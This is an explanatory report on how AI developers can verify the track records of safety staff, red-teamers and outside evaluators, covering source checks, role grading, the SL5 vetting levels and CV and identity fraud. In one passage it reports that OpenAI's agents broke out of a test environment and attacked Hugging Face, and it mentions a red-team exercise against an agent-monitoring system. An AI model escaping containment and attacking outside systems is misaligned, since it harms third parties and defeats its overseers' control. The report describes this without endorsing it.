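# Verifying the track records of safety staff, red-teamers and third-party AI evaluators

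## What is checked, in whom, and why

AI developers, the companies that build and train AI models (also called labs), depend on people who guard their systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and report on the risks. Governments and the public also depend on these people, usually indirectly. A track record is the past work, results, failures and conduct of such a person or organisation. Verifying it means checking whether what they claim about their past is true.

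Checks matter most for safety-critical roles, jobs in which someone could cause serious harm by misusing access or by delivering a wrong or dishonest safety finding. The two dangers call for somewhat different evidence. A security engineer who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a danger if disloyal, however skilled. An evaluator can do damage just by misreading a test, because a developer may rely on the result when deciding to release a model.

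### Who the people are, and who pays them

A developer's own safety and security staff test its models, monitor them in use, and protect weights and code from theft. The developer hires and pays these staff, and its managers act on the staff's findings. Outsiders mostly see this work through the system card, a report that often accompanies a new model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, system cards can give little detail about how the developer reached its results.

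Red-teamers attack or misuse an AI system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They may be employees of the developer, paid contractors, or outside volunteers who report flaws, sometimes for a reward. Anyone with the same access can confirm a successful attack by repeating it, but when a red-teamer finds nothing, the result alone doesn't show whether the model is robust or the tester is poor. It therefore matters a great deal who did the testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its report on third-party assessments that the outcome depends heavily on the tester's skill and creativity, and that even expert teams can miss new methods of attack.

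Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer, or people working for them, that assess its models or safety practices. Most are small nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce, but some are for-profit firms, such as Vals AI and the consultancy Accenture. Their funding varies. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays Accenture directly. Anthropic thinks the money should in the long run come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

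The developer decides which evaluators to let in and for how long, no matter who pays them. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, one fewer than agreed. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. The readers of such an evaluation include the developer's board, governments and the public, few of whom had any say in choosing the evaluator.

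The three groups overlap. In October 2026 METR's *Updates* listed an exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Both were third-party evaluators because of who employed them, but their task was red-teaming, and they worked on the developer's internal defences.

### Four questions a check can answer

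Almost every check in use answers one of these:

- Is this the person they claim to be?
- Can they do the work?
- Have they behaved honestly?
- Do they have ties that would bias their judgement of the company they assess?

The last concerns conflicts of interest, which may be financial (a shareholding), personal (a spouse on the payroll) or career-related (the hope of a job).

Passing one check is little evidence that a candidate would pass the others. Suppose a developer wants a contractor to test whether its new model helps with attacks on power grids. The candidate's passport is genuine, and her university confirms her doctorate. On a practice system in which the examiner has hidden ten flaws, she finds nine. But two years earlier she billed another client for forty tests, ran twenty-five and made up the rest. Her husband also owns shares in the developer, which will lose value if the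 launch is delayed. She rightly passes the identity check and the skills test, but neither could have revealed the made-up results or the shares. Conversely, an honest candidate with no conflicts of interest may be bad at finding flaws.

Competence and independence can conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have careers that have crossed those of the people they assess. If he is right, a developer that insists on assessors with no ties at all will have to accept less competent ones.

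All four also apply to organisations. Checking identity can involve tracing a change of name. The nonprofit METR was called ARC Evals until December 2023, so anyone looking up its early work needs to know the old name. Competence is harder to check than identity, because an organisation's past results are partly the work of individuals who may have left.

### Self-reported history and the primary source

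Most of what anyone knows about a candidate starts as self-reported history, meaning claims backed only by the word of the person or organisation making them. CVs and evaluators' lists of past clients are examples. Primary-source verification means checking a claim with whoever holds the original record. For a degree, the checker writes to the university, at an address the checker has found independently, and asks whether it awarded that degree to that person in that year. A diploma scan from the candidate doesn't count, because the candidate could have altered it.

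The same distinction applies to evaluators. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. This is self-reported, and those five companies hold the records that would confirm it. Some claims fall between the two categories. CNBC took its figure for METR's 2024 contributions, $13.6 million, from the group's filing with the US tax authority. METR supplied that figure too, but it is more reliable than a claim on a website because the tax authority can penalise false statements.

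A self-report is more credible when it reflects badly on the organisation that made it. In August 2026, METR (2026) described how an attacker got into one of its systems through an app that staff had built with AI-generated code. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. The attacker stole a key to publicly available models and over three weeks ran up usage worth about $600,000, which the models' developer had given METR for free. Few organisations would invent such a story about themselves, so the admission is credible. METR also believes that the attacker reached no sensitive information, but this claim deserves less belief because it favours METR and rests on METR's own investigation.

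The primary source is also not always neutral. A former employer holds the record of when somebody worked there, but may be in a dispute with that person about why they left. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A future employer who phoned OpenAI could confirm the dates and hear the company's reason, but couldn't establish from the call whether that reason was fair.

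### Why it became pressing in 2026

For most of the field's short history, outside evaluators got limited access to a model shortly before release, which capped the harm a dishonest or careless one could do. The potential harm increased during 2026.

Part of the pressure came from evaluators. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued in July that public release is no longer the barrier that matters for harm. Some of his colleagues in the field want to test models during training, which would give outsiders access to unreleased models. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then brought in METR staff to help establish what had happened.

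In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, third parties who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic has since brought in staff from Accenture and six researchers from METR. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. How closely these arrangements match the pledge is disputed. The commentator thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the engagements are short pilots, without access to the company's internal chat and with limits on whom the evaluators may talk to. Even so, the agreements cover unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which is far more access than a tester would need to leak something valuable.

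The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September came between the pledge and OpenAI's agreements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary document, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on whether their controls function, to have an internal team check those controls, and to have a board committee receive reports from both. A board may therefore now rely on people it has no means of judging. The accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and each company decides for itself who is fit to do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the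 answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, but the question is still valid. California has legislated for a state register of AI auditors.

The supply of evaluators is small and growing fast. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR's published funding figures show the growth at one of them. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced that its share of a large philanthropic grant was about $17 million. A year later, in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it was seeking about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in all. METR says that by mid-August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. These figures are not directly comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but that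 difference cannot account for such a large increase.

Headcount has grown much more slowly. In the spring of 2026, the Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person nonprofit. METR has since listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff on its website, plus leadership and policy staff, and in October CNBC put the full-time total at fewer than 50. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has complained of struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money.

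When money is plentiful and qualified people are few, employers are tempted to check less, though there is no evidence that METR or anyone else has done so. What there is to check depends on the kind of recruit. The new staff in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) include researchers from top doctoral programmes and contractors who moved into permanent jobs. METR has already watched the contractors work, which is about the best evidence of competence an employer can have. A new graduate may have no earlier evaluations to examine.

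### What developers publish about their vetting

Very little is checked. The closest thing to a common statement of practice is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices, which draws on member companies' publications and on talks with their security experts. It cites version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, so it dates from 2024 or later.

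The brief has a passage on insider threats, the danger that a company's own personnel cause harm. The Forum recommends five things there:

- giving each person the least access the job requires, and requiring two or more people for critical operations
- keeping credentials, permissions and access records up to date
- monitoring behaviour and logging actions
- labelling sensitive information
- training staff to notice insider threats

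"Credentials" in the second item means logins and the like, not degrees. Every item on the list concerns someone who already has the job, so the list includes no checks before hiring, such as a call to a former employer or background screening (a search of criminal, financial and similar records before a person gets access).

The Forum's public brief on the leading developers' shared approach to insider threats leaves out candidate screening. This doesn't show that developers don't screen. The Forum offers the brief as a starting point and also points firms to ISO 27001, an international security standard whose controls include screening candidates. A company might also keep quiet about its vetting to avoid helping anyone trying to get past it.

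The Frontier Model Forum has written at more length about outside assessors. In its report on third-party assessments, it asks for expertise suited to the risk, independence of judgement, and "security readiness", meaning that assessors must show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they get it. It also urges careful selection, because the quality of outside methods varies. The Forum doesn't explain how a developer should check an assessor's past for these qualities, and it says standards for qualification and accreditation (a formal finding by an outside body that an organisation is competent at a stated kind of testing) are still at an early stage. Medicine, aviation, finance, accounting and government clearance have had to develop procedures for such checks over decades, and much of the usable evidence on whether they work comes from those fields.

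## Matching the depth of checking to the role

Government clearance levels are set for the job before anyone considers an applicant. In the UK, the department responsible for a post sets the level, according to the official guidance *National security vetting*. AI developers could also decide how much checking each role needs before they know who the applicants are. An employer who decides later may check a well-recommended applicant too lightly, or demand weeks of checks on a stranger who will only use the public version of a model.

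### Two scales

A developer can sort most roles by asking how much harm the person could do with the access the job gives them, and how much harm would follow if they reported something false, by mistake or on purpose. The grades of low, medium and high used here are illustrative, and a developer could draw the lines elsewhere.

A role is low on the access scale if the person uses only what the public can use. It is medium if they can query an unreleased model or read unpublished results of dangerous tests. It is high if they could copy, rebuild or alter the model. That covers anyone who can move the weights, see the training data in bulk, or switch off the safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests).

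Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) attempt to grade access in detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank. After consulting 39 experts, they rated each kind of access an evaluator might get against risks such as theft of the model. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. Querying a model and seeing evaluation results were rated lowest overall, but querying was rated high for the risk that someone gets round the safeguards, and seeing evaluation results was rated high for the risk that sensitive findings leak by accident. The ratings are expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, so they are good for little more than ranking roles roughly.

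The depth of checking should depend on the model's safeguards as well as the kind of access. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, developers sometimes give US government testers versions with reduced safeguards. Someone who can query such a version doesn't need to defeat the safeguards, so the role calls for deeper checking than one with ordinary query access.

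A role's place on the reliance scale depends on what people will do with a finding and whether anyone would catch an error before they act. A role rates low if someone else repeats the work before acting on it, and medium if the finding is one of several independent ones. It rates high if a decision, such as whether to release a model, depends mainly on that person's word. Roles that involve reporting that a test found nothing tend to rate higher, because such reports are hard to confirm.

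US government vetting provides a precedent for this. RAND, an American research institute, describes "public trust" positions, which involve no classified information but in which poor judgement or misconduct could damage government operations or public confidence. Agencies still vet the people who hold them. The idea applies to AI evaluation better than the vetting itself, since a decision about someone's suitability for government work doesn't establish whether they can run a good experiment.

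The access and reliance grades are best kept separate. Someone with high access and low reliance would average out at medium, as would someone with the opposite grades, yet they need almost entirely different checks. The access grade should determine the depth of background screening, any review of foreign contacts, and monitoring. The reliance grade should determine how closely anyone examines past work, past failures and ties to the company. Both grades require a confirmed identity and some evidence of honesty.

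### The five levels in the SL5 standard

The fullest public scheme for grading jobs at AI developers comes from work on protecting model weights. RAND (2024) defined five security levels for AI systems, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should withstand. An SL5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could achieve this at the time.

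The SL5 Task Force, a project of a US nonprofit, is trying to change that. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. The contributors they thank include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Current best practice at AI developers falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, so the draft is a target for developers.

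Its personnel controls use a separate scale that applies to jobs rather than systems. Every position gets a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the holder's access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the ones a developer has decided need SL5 protection.

| Level | Who it covers | Vetting | What the person agrees to | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Staff with baseline corporate access | Disclosure form | Confidentiality and being monitored | Periodic criminal checks and account audits |
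| SenL-2 | Staff with more sensitive access | Disclosure form | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive again | Disclosure form | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | More intensive |
| SenL-4 | More sensitive again | Form, plus verified interviews with the person and referees | Also to joint approval of critical operations and notice of travel | More intensive again |
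| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights | As SenL-4 | Also to special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving | Intensive monitoring of their use of restricted systems |

Version 0.1 leaves the exact boundaries of the levels to a companion document, the SenL Framework. The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances but limited to sources that a private employer can lawfully consult. The interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5 test character and reliability, and a referee may know about things the candidate left off the form.

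The levels differ less in how often employers rescreen staff than in the interviews, monitoring and obligations. Employers rescreen a SenL-1 employee every 18 months and a SenL-5 custodian every 13, which over ten years means six or seven rounds for the employee and nine for the custodian. They also rescreen when someone moves to a higher-level job or when monitoring turns up a warning sign, and they review the level of every position once a year. A researcher whose project comes to need the weights halfway through should therefore not stay at her old level.

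The draft leaves open whether any of this is enough. The attackers it considers have resources comparable to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A form and some interviews seem unlikely to expose an agent whom such an organisation has carefully prepared. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and ask whether developers will need help from government.

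In the meantime they rely on rules that still work when vetting has failed. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Only SenL-5 holders may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. A spy who gets through the interviews would still need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

### A lighter scheme, and what both leave out

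In July 2026, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* made a more modest proposal for how US developers might vet foreign staff without shutting them out. It followed a dispute over exports in June, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

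The scheme has three tiers. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their status and a search for their names on official lists. People who query unreleased models, or who run cyber evaluations or tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, would also face a review of their substantive foreign contacts. This review is modelled on US arms-export rules, under which such contacts include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. The few people who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, which carries on after access begins. The developer would assess them on factors that the government uses for clearances, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

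The SL5 draft and Just Security differ most clearly on the lowest-level roles. The draft has even SenL-1 staff fill in the long disclosure form, whereas Just Security would have most foreign employees do almost nothing. The draft's position makes sense if a hostile state might recruit an office manager as a way in. For a developer whose other defences are nowhere near SL5, it looks like a lot of paperwork for little protection. A reasonable minimum for all staff would be the UK government's baseline standard, which covers identity, employment history, right to work and criminal record, according to Government Digital and Data's *The vetting process*.

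Both schemes grade roles by access, not by how much others rely on a person's findings. Just Security puts people who run weapons-related tests in its middle tier because they might come across controlled information, not because they might misread a result. The SL5 draft reprints official guidance on how US agencies grade jobs, which covers the damage misconduct could do to the "efficiency or integrity of the service" as well as to national security, but the draft's own levels consider only access. That is a fair choice for a security standard, but a developer that used the standard as its whole vetting policy would give its lightest checks to anyone who writes safety reports without access to the models.

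### Five roles on both scales

Consider five people whose work bears on the same new model.

| Role | Access | Reliance | Checks because of access | Checks because of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer red-teamer | Low | Low | Identity, if there is a reward to pay | None on the person; the developer repeats the attack |
| Biosecurity contractor | Medium | High | Baseline checks, review of foreign contacts | Qualifications confirmed at the source, past evaluations, seeded test, past misconduct, financial ties |
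| Safety researcher with weight access | High | Low | Baseline checks, disclosure form, interviews, continuous vetting, two-person rule | Normal hiring tests; colleagues rerun the experiments |
| Embedded evaluator | High | High | As for the researcher | As for the contractor, plus any hope of a job at the developer |
| Lead author of the safety report | Low | High | Baseline checks | As for the contractor, plus a second reader who sees the raw results |

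A volunteer red-teamer attacks the public version of an earlier model and reports whatever works. The developer can try the attack within the hour, so the volunteer's track record hardly matters. But if the developer later announces that 500 volunteers attacked the new model and none succeeded, the public is relying on the group's skill. The developer could test that skill by planting a flaw in a practice version and seeing whether anyone finds it, which is called a seeded test.

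A biosecurity contractor might have two weeks with an unreleased model, its safeguards reduced, to judge whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. She has no access to the weights, but few people can second-guess her conclusion, and a wrong "no" could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Most of the effort spent checking her background should therefore go into her earlier work.

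The safety researcher, by contrast, studies the model's internal workings and could steal it, but his reliance grade is low. Colleagues rerun his code before anyone acts on his results, so a mistake is likely to waste some of the team's time and do little other harm. If the developer started to cite his results as the main evidence that the model was safe, his reliance grade would have to rise.

The embedded evaluator needs nearly every check. OpenAI's November agreements extend to training data, and Hurel and colleagues rate access to such data as a high risk because it could help an adversary rebuild the model. The developer's board, and perhaps the public, will also rely on this person's reports.

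A developer can't apply its staff rules unchanged to an embedded evaluator. The SL5 draft limits second jobs from SenL-3 upwards, and an embedded evaluator works for someone else by definition. Restrictions that apply after they leave could stop evaluators from speaking about what they saw or from assessing a competitor. The developer also has good reason to log what an evaluator does with the model, but much less reason to read the evaluator's messages to their own organisation.

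The lead author should get the same scrutiny of past work as the contractor, even though she works from written summaries with the dangerous details removed. Board members and officials may read only her report, so if she writes it carelessly or dishonestly, she could undo the work of all the others. Checks based on access alone would miss this risk, because they would treat her like someone in the accounts department. Someone with access to the raw results should also compare them with her text.

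The developer is well placed to grade access, because it knows its own systems. A board committee that receives the reports would be a better judge of reliance than the developer, which gains from a favourable finding and may prefer not to ask hard questions about the person who made it.

### Access while the checks are running

Evaluations often have to start before checks can be completed. SecureBio had less than a week with OpenAI's Astra, so even a week of vetting begun on the first day would not have finished in time. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting if the employer adds compensating controls, but leaves defining those controls to the SenL Framework.

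Judging by the draft's ordinary rules, such controls might include an escort, a log of everything the person does, and a second person's approval for sensitive steps. Hurel and colleagues recommend measures for outside evaluators that would also suit this purpose, including logins that expire automatically and a working environment from which nothing can be exported. Expiry is important because one of the risks they list is access that outlasts its purpose.

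On the biosecurity contractor's first day, the developer could confirm her identity and search the official lists, and she could start building her tests on a public model. She would move to the unreleased model, with her activity logged, once the review of her foreign contacts is complete. The checks on her past evaluations can run at the same time.

This approach doesn't work for unsupervised access to weights. If a new researcher copies the weights in his first week, cancelling his login in the third won't undo that. Until the full checks are finished, he should either wait for access or work only with a cleared colleague beside him.

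Findings can also be provisional. If the contractor reports before she has taken her seeded test, the developer can hold off relying on her conclusion or ask a second evaluator to repeat the key experiments. But if a provisional "no danger found" arrives the day before a release, the developer is likely to treat it as final.

### The cost of checking too much

Checking also causes delays. US law may require an export licence when a foreign employee's work involves controlled technology. Each application covers one person, who must stay off that work until the application is decided, so provisional access can't avoid the delay. Just Security argues for tiers partly because they confine this burden to a few roles.

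Heavy checks also shrink the pool of people willing to do this work. Few volunteers would fill in a clearance questionnaire to report a flaw without pay. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the US were born or educated abroad. Checks that treat all of them as suspects would affect most of the field. The article doesn't estimate how many would leave or decline to apply, so the size of the loss is a guess. The SL5 draft has yet to settle how to screen people from outside the US to an equivalent standard, and a developer that can't confirm a foreign record may just pick someone local. If the remaining testers share a background, they are more likely to share blind spots, which is a particular problem in red-teaming because it depends so much on creativity.

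One way to reduce the burden is to redesign jobs so that fewer need deep checks. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. To ease the conflict, RAND proposes that researchers work through restricted software that lets them use the weights but not copy them. The safety researcher in the example might then drop from high access to medium and keep most of his productivity.

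Limiting access instead of vetting is riskier with outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that these evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. Showing an evaluator less lowers the risk of theft but makes a wrong finding more likely.

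## Confirming identity, qualifications and employment at the source

Once a developer has graded a role, it can work out which of a candidate's claims matter. A contractor whose report may determine whether a model is released has to prove most of her CV, often to people who have only met her on a video call.

### The procedure

Checking a candidate's history at the source takes six steps:

1. List every claim that would change the decision if it were false, including claims made in the interview. Split compound claims. "Led red-teaming at Northgate from 2021 to 2024" contains an employer, a role and two dates, and any of them could be wrong.
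2. For each claim, name the body that holds the original record.
3. Find that body's contact details independently, ideally through an official register. A phone number on the CV may belong to a friend.
4. Ask something the holder can answer from the record, such as "Did you award this person a doctorate in 2019?" Many holders will want the candidate's written consent first.
5. Write down who answered, when, exactly what they confirmed and how the checker found them.
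6. Take any discrepancy to the candidate before drawing a conclusion. Registrars misfile people, and people change their names.

Identity checks should come first, because a university can confirm that it gave Jane Smith a doctorate without knowing whether the applicant is Jane Smith.

Each claim ends up confirmed, contradicted or impossible to confirm. If a form has only a single box for "verified", an unticked box could mean that the claim is false or that nobody could check it. A former client's refusal to comment, for example, doesn't show that the candidate lied.

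### What confirms the claims common in this field

| Claim | Who holds the record | What a confirmation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | The university, or an agency that answers for it | Whether the university is genuine |
| Security certification | The body that issued it | Whether it is still valid, unless the checker asks |
| Security clearance | The government department that granted it | Whether the person would pass again today |
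| Employment | The employer's personnel office | What the person did there |
| Authorship | The published paper | The person's share of the work |
| Credited vulnerability | The software maker's advisory, or a public database of flaws | Whether the candidate is the person behind the credited name |
| Bug-bounty or competition result | The platform or organiser | Whether a team earned it |
| Confidential work | The client | Usually everything except dates and role |

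Degrees are easy to confirm if the checker goes to the source instead of relying on a diploma or transcript. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Addressing Credential Fraud in Higher Education* (2025) warns that people now use AI to fake both documents. The warning is plausible, although the Clearinghouse holds enrolment and degree records for most US colleges and so benefits when employers check with it.

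Authorship is easy to confirm but doesn't show how much the candidate contributed. A machine-learning paper may have a dozen authors, some of whom ran the experiments while others commented on a draft. Some papers include a statement of who did what. Where there is no statement, the checker can contact the lead author and one other co-author through their institutions and ask each separately what the candidate did. If the code is public, its change history can also help show who did what, though one person may have uploaded another's work. These checks don't establish whether the work was good.

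Credits for finding vulnerabilities often go to an online handle, which may belong to someone other than the candidate even if the advisory is genuine. The checker should therefore ask the candidate to post an agreed phrase from that account. The same applies to bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws) and red-teaming competitions with public leaderboards. The organiser can also say how many people shared the account.

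Security clearances are hard to verify because governments generally confirm them only to organisations that are themselves cleared. A developer outside that system may get no answer, and it would still need to do its own screening even if a candidate's old clearance were confirmed.

Work done under a confidentiality agreement is the hardest to confirm, and in AI evaluation it may be the most relevant experience on the CV. The checker can ask the client simply whether the candidate tested models for it between certain dates, and the candidate can ask the client for permission to confirm that much. Some clients will still refuse, particularly if they compete with the developer that is hiring. If a candidate offers to show the confidential report as proof, the developer has a good reason not to hire her, because she is willing to break a confidentiality agreement.

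### How hospitals do it

Medicine has the most developed version of this procedure. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, requires a hospital to confirm a clinician's licence, training and current competence with the original source where feasible. For some records the hospital may use an approved substitute, such as the American Medical Association's file on medical graduates. The hospital must also check the applicant against a photo ID, so that an impostor can't use a real doctor's records. It checks the licence again when it renews the clinician's permission to practise there. US law separately requires hospitals to search a national database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.

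There is little evidence on how many false claims such checks catch. *Health professionals’ licensing*, a survey of organisations that hire health workers in Ethiopia, found that 136 of them (37 percent) had some way to verify a licence, and that 40 of those 136 had discovered fake licences during recruitment. The survey counted employers rather than licences, so it gives no rate of forgery, and nobody knows how many fakes got past the employers that did check.

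Interviews with Ethiopian health managers suggest that the regulator that issues a licence is better placed than an employer to spot a forgery. In *Health care managers’ perspectives on workforce licensing practice in Ethiopia*, managers described forged licences as mainly a problem at district level, and a regional regulator said his office could easily identify a forgery once somebody brought it in. The regulator knows which licences it has issued, which a district employer cannot tell from a convincing document.

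The source can also be corrupt. Accredify's *Degree Fraud Statistics 2026* (2026), a page from a company that sells credential verification, cites the US Justice Department for a case in which three Florida schools distributed more than 7,600 fraudulent nursing diplomas. An employer who wrote to one of those schools could have been told that a fraudulent diploma was valid. The page also cites Axact, a company that ran about 370 websites for fake institutions, so finding a university's website through a search engine doesn't establish that the institution is real. For an unfamiliar institution, the checker should start from the national regulator's list and confirm that the institution was entitled to award degrees in the year in question.

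The hospital procedure only partly works for AI developers. Universities and former employers can confirm a candidate's record to a developer as easily as to a hospital. But American nurses must also pass a licensing exam, and a corrupt school can't sell them a pass. Red-teamers have no equivalent exam or licence. A developer that copies the procedure will learn where a candidate studied and worked, but will still have to test whether she can do the job.

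### How often applicants misstate their history

Kreisman, Smith and Arifin (2018), in *Employer Learning, Labor Market Signaling and the Value of College*, measured lying on CVs by checking them against college records. They collected about 561,000 CVs from a large US jobs board and matched some of them to records from the Clearinghouse, which covers about 94 percent of US students. They included only men, because women more often change their surnames, and concentrated on people early in their careers. Among 4,154 job-seekers in the part of the study on lying, 20 percent had lied about college. The researchers left out recent school-leavers so that slow finishers wouldn't be counted as liars.

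They also found that job-seekers were least likely to invent degrees in health care, education and technical trades, where an employer can easily check, and most likely to invent them in business, the liberal arts and the social sciences. In a related sample of 4,518, 29 percent had left out the only college they had attended, and most of these had not finished. A checker who confirms only what is on the CV will miss such omissions, so checkers should ask for a complete timeline and follow up any gaps.

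Kreisman and colleagues also quote a much higher figure from ADP, a background-check company, which reported that 41 percent of people in 2.6 million checks in 2001 had lied about their education. The 20 percent figure is the better guide, because ADP profits from employers' worries about this and it is unclear what the company counted as a lie.

Studies of young surgeons are more comparable to AI research, because publications help applicants get jobs in both fields. *The Outcomes of “Submitted” Publications From Applicants to Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Programs* covered 1,303 applications over three years. The applicants listed 1,636 papers as "submitted", meaning sent to a journal that had not yet decided. The researchers couldn't verify 565 of them, or 34.5 percent. They found no trace of nearly four-fifths of the 565, but this doesn't prove fraud, because journals may have rejected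 those papers. In the remainder, about 120 papers, the list of authors was wrong, so the record contradicted about 7 percent of the "submitted" papers.

*Characterization of Unpublished Manuscripts by Applicants to an Orthopedic Hand Surgery Fellowship* found that about a quarter of applicants had listed as publications papers that no journal had accepted. Some may have misunderstood the form, although most had already completed an earlier application that separated papers by publication status. The researchers note that there is little agreement about what counts as misrepresentation. An employer can avoid much of this confusion by asking whether each paper is published, accepted, under review or in preparation.

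Employers often know that applicants make false claims but don't check for them. *Research Verification in the Application Review Process for Orthopaedic Surgery Residency* surveyed people who run training programmes. Most thought somebody should verify applicants' research, but fewer than half did it. Most expected it to add 31 minutes to an hour per application. Earlier work it discusses found fewer misrepresentations where programmes asked for each paper's number in PubMed, the main medical index. That is only a correlation, but asking takes little effort. A developer could similarly require a link for every paper, advisory and competition result on a CV.

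These percentages don't apply directly to AI specialists. The twenty percent figure for young men on a general jobs board is a poor estimate for people with doctorates, and surgical trainees compete for a fixed number of places. But people probably lie more where checking is harder in AI too. AI papers usually appear online before publication, so an invented one would be easy to detect. It is more tempting to lie about who did the work on a real paper, or about private testing that nobody will discuss.

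### False identities in remote hiring

Checks at the source can fail completely when an applicant uses someone else's identity. The university and the former employer confirm the degree and the job, but both belong to a real person who knows nothing about the application.

North Korea has used this method for years to place IT workers in foreign companies. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices in cases affecting more than 70 US companies. Agents searched over 40 suspected "laptop farms", homes or offices where an accomplice keeps company laptops running so that a worker abroad appears to be in the US. Prosecutors say the main scheme ran from 2019 to 2025 and took over $3 million from 70 companies (Volz, *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*). That is little more than $40,000 per company.

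For a developer, the lost salary would matter less than the access the worker gained. A separate scheme, for which two Americans went to prison in April 2026, placed workers at more than 100 companies under at least 80 stolen identities. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) describes how one participant overseas spent several weeks inside a defence contractor's systems and obtained export-controlled data. Someone hired in the same way to test an unreleased model would have similar opportunities.

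Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* that some of the people behind the scheme allegedly used background-check firms to choose whose identities to steal. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, told Lyngaas that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for workers in such schemes and claim to have done the checks. A developer that hires red-teamers through an agency should therefore ask to see the agency's records and repeat the identity check itself.

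Townhall's *Ukrainian Man Ran 'Upworksell.com' to Sell Stolen Identities for Overseas IT Workers* (2026), which relies on court documents, describes a man who sold and rented out stolen identities that workers used on freelance platforms. If a contractor can rent an identity, a long-standing account with good reviews is weak evidence about the person now using it.

An FBI official said in July 2026 that the bureau had just found a North Korean remote IT worker working for a US federal agency, according to Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026). Experts told the outlet that the official was probably referring to a contractor, because direct federal employees go through much more thorough identity checks.

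It is not publicly known whether any leading AI developer has hired such a worker. Prosecutors tend to describe the employers only by type, such as a software company in California. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case closer to the field, in which an applicant to a security firm posed as an "AI architect". Several small checks revealed that the claimed experience involved tools that didn't yet exist, different versions of the CV conflicted, a hurricane mentioned in conversation had never happened, and the delivery address for the laptop was wrong. An interviewer who knows the field can do the first check in minutes, since AI tools have precise release dates.

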